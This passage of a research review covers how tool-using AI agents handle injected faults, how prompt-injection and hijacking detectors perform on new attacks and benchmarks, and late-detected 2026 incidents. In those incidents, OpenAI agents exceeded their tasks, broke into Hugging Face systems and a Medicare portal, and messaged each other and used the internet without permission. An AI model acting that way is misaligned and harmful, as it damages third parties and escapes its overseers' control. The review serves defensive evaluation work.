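The best of five agent configurations used a DeepSeek model and passed 105 of the 120 scenarios, while the weakest used a Llama model and passed 77. All five did worst when a tool returned bad data without an error message. The DeepSeek agent passed 29 of these 40 scenarios and 76 of the other 80, while the Llama agent passed 13 and 64. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion. Two agents noticed the year and gave the 2024 figure, but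 the other three presented the old number as current.

The researchers then tested fixes on the Llama agent. Automatic retries raised its success on timeouts and similar errors from as low as 30% to 100%. This overstates the benefit of retries, because the injected fault affected only one call and the retry received the good result. Retries even helped with refused permissions, which in practice would usually persist. With out-of-date data, the agent passed only three or four of ten scenarios, whichever fix was used. With empty results, all the fixes together raised its score from one in ten to seven in ten.

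The workbench confirms a fix if every check that failed in the second run passes in the third. It doesn't require the other checks to keep passing, so a fix that causes a new problem could still count as confirmed. The scores also come only from runs with a fault, so they don't measure how often an agent would reject a good result.

It is unclear how well these faults represent real ones. The researchers adapted 56 scenarios from other benchmarks and wrote the other 64. Each scenario contains a single fault. Their list of faults has no direct equivalent of, for example, a server that ignores a configuration setting, although state and configuration faults make up 17% of those Owotogbe and colleagues counted. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest drawing injected faults from their own taxonomy instead.

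### Does naming the failed check help?

Dubey tested whether finding a fault leads to a repair by returning each of 55 failed runs to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and letting it continue live. The agent received different information each time, and the figures are averages of three repetitions.

| What the agent received | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% |
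| The name of the failed check, with no values | 45% |
| A general instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The check's finding, including values | 36% |
| An instruction to use its calculator | 28% |

Only the 45% result remains statistically significant after a correction for the number of methods tested. Giving the agent the answer did not help further, even though 26 of the 55 messages with values contained the correct total. Giving the agent the name of the failed check raised the success rate over all 120 runs from 52% to 73%. No correct run got worse, because the checks had raised no false alarms.

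The comparison with plain re-running shows that the message helped, but it doesn't show that naming the check made the difference. A general instruction recovered 36%, only about five runs fewer, and Dubey compared each message only with plain re-running. The name of a failed check also identifies a symptom, such as a total that doesn't add up, and may give little information about the decisive step.

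In another 25 runs with injected faults, re-running the task reliably fixed only one type of fault, sudden changes of goal, which it corrected in four of five cases. When the tool was broken, the retry returned the same broken result. The best response there was to stop early, and the monitor ended looping runs after 10 steps instead of 30. Identifying the faulty component can therefore prevent a pointless retry even when it doesn't lead to a repair.

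### Repairing failed banking tasks

*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate diagnosis on τ-bench. The system links the steps of a failed run that share data, then looks for unusual groups of steps, partly by comparing them with a model trained on successful runs. A language model uses the suspicious steps to write a diagnosis and instructions for the next attempt. If the agent departs from the instructions during that attempt, the system can remind it of them. The agent got up to three new attempts at each task.

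| Method, with Qwen3.7-max as the agent | Banking, 83 failed tasks | All three domains, 123 failed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain re-running | 26.5% | 43.1% |
| Diagnosis before each attempt | 47.0% | 60.2% |
| Diagnosis and reminders | 59.0% | 69.1% |

The full system also used about 13% fewer tokens than plain re-running. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the system repaired 65.1% of 86 failed banking tasks. On the banking tasks, asking the Qwen agent to reflect on its own failure was no better than plain re-running.

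The diagnosis seems to help without finding the exact step. The suspicious region included the first wrong or missing action in 56 of 78 banking failures. The single most suspicious step was typically 5.5 steps away from that action, barely closer than the 6.0 steps for a method that always looked near the end. Yet when Zhao and colleagues removed the model trained on successful runs, the repair rate on the banking tasks fell to 27.7%, about the same as simply re-running them.

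Good instructions also lose their effect as a run continues. Without reminders, half of the repeated runs had broken an instruction by step 13. In banking, half had done so by step 8. With reminders, the agent completed 13 banking tasks that it otherwise failed, but it failed three that it had completed without them. Those three runs received an average of 29 reminders, compared with 11 in the runs that benefited, and the agent sometimes kept revising its plan instead of acting.

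Almost all the banking failures were the agent's own mistakes, such as a wrong argument or a missing call, so the results provide little evidence about repairing a faulty server. The system also relied on the benchmark to identify which runs had failed and when a repair had worked. For the accounts assistant, a postcondition check would have to do this, and before retrying a failed payment, the system would have to find out whether the money had already left the account.

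## How well the checks catch new attacks

Most of the failures described so far were accidents, such as a lost reply or a table with missing rows. An attacker makes a run fail on purpose, and may do it in a way nobody has prepared for. A new attack is one of a kind that was not available when someone wrote, trained or tuned the check. Good results on known attacks may not carry over to new ones. One detector discussed below caught 95% of the attacks in one test set and 2% in another, at the same rate of false alarms.

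### Attacks that arrive through tools

An attacker can reach an agent through its tools in five main ways, and each leaves different evidence.

| Attack | When it arrives | Signal | Check that reads the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile instructions in a result | With the reply to a normal call | Text addressed to the agent, then a call whose arguments came from that text | A text detector on the result, or a rule about where arguments may come from |
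| Misleading tool description | When the server registers its tools, before any call | Instructions in the description, or a description that doesn't match the code | A scan and a human review before approval |
| Definition changed after approval | When the harness next fetches the list of tools | A changed fingerprint | A comparison with the stored fingerprint |
| Compromised server | With any reply, in the usual format | Results that disagree with an independent record | A comparison with a second source |
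| Harmless-looking calls that do harm together | With the last call in the sequence | Money or data moving in a way the task doesn't need | A rule that covers the whole sequence |

Wang and colleagues point out that a flat log can show that an agent read a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model.

A detector that screens only tool results doesn't check tool descriptions. *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark of misleading tool descriptions, also found that attacks through results and attacks through descriptions aren't interchangeable, because instructions written for tool results succeeded much less often when moved into tool descriptions. A detector's good score against hostile results is therefore weak evidence that it would catch hostile descriptions.

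A compromised server is harder to recognise because its replies have the right format and come from the expected place. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on recorded sessions in which an attacker had changed the arguments of calls, falsified the replies or done both. In 82% of these sessions, the attacker had done both. An attacker might falsify a reply to show that a failed safety check had passed.

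One type of detector read only the tool's name, the length of the reply and a short code calculated from the arguments. On unfamiliar tasks, it reached an AUROC of 0.640, where 0.5 is chance. The same type of detector reached 0.891 when it could read the text of the arguments and replies. Both scores may be too high, because the healthy sessions came from eight models while the attacks all targeted one, so a detector could score well partly by recognising the model.

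Some attacks leave no signal where a detector would look. *DriftNet* (2026) presents a detector that reads whole runs. It made 26 errors on 1,722 runs, including 12 missed attacks. In nine of those 12, the tool result that was supposed to contain the hostile instruction had no readable instruction. If the attack left any trace in the text, it appeared in a later step. The runs were artificial, so some of these cases may be mistakes in the data.

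### Patterns, rules and departures from normal

A pattern detector compares text or behaviour with past attacks. It may search for fixed phrases or be a small model trained on thousands of examples. It catches only attacks that resemble the examples its makers had.

A stated rule describes what must not happen, such as a payment to an unknown account. It catches any new attack that breaks the rule, whatever method the attacker used.

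An anomaly detector, such as Dubey's cumulative sum, learns what healthy runs look like and flags departures from them. It catches a new attack only if the attack looks unusual, and it also flags legitimate runs that are unfamiliar.

Suppose a fraudster sends the accounts assistant a monthly statement in Harlow Print's name, with the fraudster's account number at the bottom. The firm trained its pattern detector on emails that give agents orders. This statement gives none, so it is a new attack for that detector. An employee then asks the assistant to pay the balance.

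The pattern detector finds nothing, because the statement looks like hundreds of harmless ones. The payee rule raises an alarm before the payment, because the account doesn't appear in the bank's data. The rule's author didn't need to foresee a forged statement. The anomaly detector raises no alarm, because the agent makes the usual three calls in the usual order, with a typical amount.

Small changes to the story give different results.

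| Situation | Pattern detector | Payee rule | Anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forged statement leads to a payment | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it |
| The forged statement politely requests a list of the firm's suppliers, and the agent emails it | Probably misses it | Misses it, because no money moves | Catches it if the assistant rarely sends email |
| Harlow Print really does change banks | No alarm | False alarm | No alarm |
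| The firm pays forty suppliers in one run for the first time | No alarm | No alarm | False alarm |

A firm can run all three detectors and act on any alarm, but the false alarms accumulate. If the detectors flag 1%, 5% and 10% of healthy runs, together they will flag between 10% and 16%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap. A single rule can also raise many false alarms. In the replay study by Kekatos and colleagues, the payee rule flagged 24% of healthy banking runs.

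### Attacks held out of training

Researchers can estimate how well a detector will handle new attacks by testing it on attacks left out of its training. The results depend heavily on how much those attacks differ from the ones it was trained on.

The best result comes from *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026). Its detector, AdvGuard, looks for prompts that try to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. The researchers trained AdvGuard on three families of such prompts and tested it on a fourth, then repeated this so that each family was left out of training once. AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98% of the unfamiliar attacks with no false alarms. Each test included about 1,000 harmless prompts, so the true false-alarm rate could be up to about 0.4%.

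This result is weak evidence about tool calls, because AdvGuard reads what a user types. The held-out attack family also had the same aim as the other three, so only its method was new.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) is closer to an agent's situation. It covers planted instructions that take effect only when a condition is met. The researchers used separate sets of parts, such as opening phrases and conditions, to build the training and test instructions, so the detector was tested on unfamiliar combinations, hidden in ordinary business emails. It caught 88.0% of the attacks and flagged 4.7% of the harmless documents. If 1% of documents contained such an attack, about one alarm in six would be real.

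The same detector had a near-perfect AUROC of 0.9999 when it was given each instruction without a surrounding email. The paper warns against treating that score as an estimate of performance in use. Even the realistic test covers only new wordings of one kind of attack.

### One detector, three sets of attacks

A harder test changes the attack, the tools and the data format at the same time. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen detectors that screen text for hostile instructions before an agent reads it, along with two general language models used as judges.

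Two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, include the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without any model to collect tool results that were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data, ran the same calls again, and labelled every result that had changed as hostile. A third benchmark, BIPIA, hides instructions in emails, tables and answers about code.

For each detector and test set, Liu chose the threshold that flagged 1% of harmless texts. The first three columns of figures show detection at that threshold, and the last shows false alarms at the detector's default setting.

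| Detector | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 10.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
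| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% | – |

A firm that chose its detector by BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which misses almost every attack on AgentDojo. Even these figures somewhat overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because Liu set each threshold on the same harmless texts used in the test, while a firm has to set its threshold in advance.

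False alarms were more predictable, in that detectors that flagged many harmless results on AgentDojo tended to do so on τ-bench as well. But false alarms on ordinary prose didn't predict false alarms on tool results. ProtectAI v2, another detector in the study, flagged 1.2% of ordinary emails and 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo results. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a banking tool's message "Password updated." A task usually involves several results, so PIGuard at its default setting would have interrupted 59.8% of harmless AgentDojo tasks.

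A firm can easily measure a detector's false alarms by running it on results from the firm's own tools. Measuring how well it catches new attacks is much harder, because the firm has no examples of them to test it on.

### What the detectors had learned

PIGuard's training data is public, so Liu could look for the cause of its uneven results. The data contained 1,116 complete BIPIA examples. None of the attack texts in Liu's BIPIA test were among them, so the attacks were technically unseen. But the training and test examples came from the same source and had the same form, which seems to account for much of the 95.1%.

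The τ-bench test compared familiar and unfamiliar attacks more directly. Liu had planted 62 attack texts in its tool results, and PIGuard had trained on 53 of them as short prompts, not inside tool results. Training on an attack's exact words gave no advantage when the surrounding text was new. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the results that contained one of those 53 texts and 55.8% of those that contained one of the other nine.

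Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks. Liu checked the five training sources that contained agent or tool data and found no copies of the test attacks, although the search could not detect paraphrases. Those sources did contain documents and tool results with planted instructions, so they resembled the test data in form. For a firm choosing a detector, this suggests that training on similar inputs matters more than a long list of known attacks.

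The attacker's aim also affects detection. BIPIA includes instructions to do an unrelated but harmless task, such as answering another question. No method except PIGuard caught more than 39% of these, and most caught 20% or less. Such attacks do less damage than a false payment, but the results show that detectors can miss most attacks in a category that their training barely covered.

### Why familiar attacks are easy to recognise

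A detector can score well on a test set by recognising how researchers built it. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) found such shortcuts in two benchmarks.

In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in no healthy run. Searching for those phrases gave an AUROC of 0.998 without analyzing what the agent did. In AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 artificial runs, the number "2026" appeared in 74.2% of the healthy training runs and only 4.6% of the attacked ones, so a detector could use the year as evidence that a run was safe.

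Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo. They built one of the five from DriftNet's published design because DriftNet's makers had not released the code.

| What the detector reads | AUROC on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as the number of calls | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
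| Behaviour and tool names | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| The order of tool calls, with behaviour | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| The meaning of each step (DriftNet's design) | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word frequencies in the whole text | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

All five detectors did about as well as chance on the new benchmark. At the threshold set in training, the detector that used behaviour and tool names flagged 22.5% of hijacked AgentDojo runs and 22.4% of healthy ones. The last column shows that all five could learn to detect these attacks from AgentDojo data, although the high scores there partly reflect the fixed phrases.

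The benchmarks differ in their tools, attacks, agents and definitions of a successful attack, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the failure. The transfer also went in only one direction. Still, many published tests would not reveal such a failure. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of similar detectors and found that six had no test on a second benchmark or source.

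Randomly splitting one dataset into training and test runs can also inflate a score, because runs of the same task end up in both sets and the detector can learn which tools belong to which task. In Zavrak's experiment, the detector without access to the text scored 0.898 with a random split and 0.640 when the test contained only new tasks.

### Training on harmless look-alikes

One remedy is to train a detector on harmless examples that share the superficial features of an attack. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested this on small classifiers that read an agent model's internal states. They found that the usual test for such classifiers was too easy, because the lengths of the texts and their position in the conversation were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without using the model.

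They therefore added two kinds of harmless example to the training data: the same conversation with the attack removed, and harmless text formatted like an attack. The ranges below cover six models, in applications the classifiers had trained on.

| Harmless case | Flagged after standard training | Flagged after training with look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| The same conversation without the attack | 41–80% | 4–27% |
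| Harmless text formatted like an attack | 92–98% | 3–16% |

With a threshold set on normal traffic, the improved classifier caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 91% for the standard one. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but detection varied with the model and the threshold. The added examples seem to remove some false shortcuts without ensuring that the classifier recognises attacks in every application.

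### New tools can look like attacks

Like anomaly detectors, detectors trained on labelled attacks can flag legitimate behaviour that is new to them, even when only the tools have changed.

Abbasi and colleagues tested this by hiding the names of a growing share of AgentDrift's tools. The runs themselves stayed the same.

| Detector | Healthy runs flagged, all tools familiar | Healthy runs flagged, no tools familiar |
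|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and tool names | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| The order of tool calls, with behaviour | 4.5% | 73.7% |
| The same, trained with some tool names hidden | 5.3–7.0% across the whole test | 5.3–7.0% across the whole test |

The detector that reads the order of calls has a placeholder for unknown tools. Every tool in the training data was known, so the detector never learned how to treat the placeholder, which pushed healthy runs towards an alarm in use. Hiding a fifth of the tool names at random during training largely prevented this. When every tool was unknown, the improved detector's false alarms hardly increased, but its AUROC still fell from 0.943 to 0.794, meaning it was worse at telling attacks from healthy runs.

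In a related test, Abbasi and colleagues removed a whole field of work, such as banking or email, from the training data. They then reset the threshold with 200 unlabelled runs from the missing field. This reduced the simpler detector's average false-alarm rate, but only to 22–31%. In a similar test of the call-order detector, with attacks in 2% of runs, the detection rate fell to 12–27%. A firm that adds a tool server therefore can't assume that moving the threshold will restore a detector's accuracy.

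### Comparing each action with the request

At each step, AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta, has a language model compare the agent's actions with the user's request and judge whether the agent has started working towards something else. It doesn't show the model any tool results, so its judgment can't depend on the wording of an attack. It wasn't trained on AgentDrift or AgentDojo, but Meta had evaluated its prompt on AgentDojo and may have adjusted the prompt to do well there.

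Abbasi and colleagues ran it with two models. The last column shows the precision they calculated for a 2% attack rate.

| Model and benchmark | Hijacked runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

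The monitor detected attacks well on both benchmarks, which none of the trained detectors did in the transfer test. But with Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged eight times as many harmless runs on AgentDrift as on AgentDojo, partly because AgentDrift includes harmless runs designed to resemble attacks.

The monitor would probably miss the forged statement from Harlow Print. The employee asked for a payment to Harlow Print, the agent made one, and the monitor has no information about where the account number came from. It may be more useful against attacks that make an agent do something visibly unrelated to its task.

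### What counts as a detection

Some systems have three possible verdicts (allow, block or send to a person), which makes their scores easy to misread. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) gives two sets of figures for the same run of one defence.

| How the score treats "send to a person" | Attacks detected | Harmless records flagged |
|---|---|---|
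| As an alarm | 94.77% | 11.70% |
| As no alarm | 0.80% | 1.51% |

The defence blocked hardly any attacks itself. It sent 68.5% of all records to a reviewer, and almost all of its detections depended on that review. The figures imply that about 70% of the test records were attacks, so it would send a smaller share in ordinary use, but reviewers would still receive roughly one in ten harmless records. The 94.77% figure also holds only if reviewers recognise every attack they receive.

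The average score also provides almost no evidence about most types of attack, because the test set has so few examples of them. Two of the 31 labelled attack types account for 3,393 of the 3,479 malicious records, and fifteen have only one record each. This version of the defence missed seven types, each with a single record.

Liu treats the measured detection rates as upper bounds, because attackers who know a defence can adapt to it.

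### Alarms before the Hugging Face intrusion

Two incidents from 2026 show how long it can take to recognise unanticipated behaviour. In both, OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned tasks without an outside attacker directing them. In July, agents in a security evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report and Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

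| Date | Who noticed what |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an evaluation and let it continue |
| 5 July | Another alert followed an outage. Staff took the affected service offline, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems |
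| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by autonomous agents, and OpenAI asked whether it was affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | The companies compared findings, and OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents |

Monitoring tools raised two alarms before the intrusion began, so a lack of alarms was not the main problem. A detection rate that counts alarms would have recorded a success on 27 June. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. The company accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

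OpenAI also says that its product guardrails, which were not active in the evaluation, would have detected the incident. It reached that conclusion after learning of the incident, so the claim has the same weakness as a test on familiar attacks.

### What the logs later revealed

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents, in about 6,280 groups, between 9 and 13 July. According to its account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), investigators recovered the agents' logs from a service where the agents had run code, then matched the entries with Hugging Face's own platform logs. The count covers only actions the investigators could recover, so the true number may be higher.

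The investigators also used a language model to interpret the logs. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, two commercial models refused because the logs contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model, which it could run without the provider's restrictions. A firm that plans to use a model this way should test in advance whether the model will process such material.

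Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the two earlier alerts and the decisions that followed them.

### The delay in the Medicare case

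The other incident took much longer to become known. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) cites the Australian prime minister for that date. ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released to parliament, puts the access in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time.

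OpenAI's security team found the incident in a later review of billions of agent runs, not through an alarm at the time, and had recorded it internally by 12 August, 55 days after the access. On 10 September, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. The agency's security staff found the email the next day in a routine check of a public inbox and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

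The Australian government's systems did not detect the access. Its investigation will also examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI could still establish much of what the agent had done from the stored records. It told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. Services Australia then searched its own logs to check whether the agent had done anything else. Neither organisation could rule out access that its logs had not recorded.
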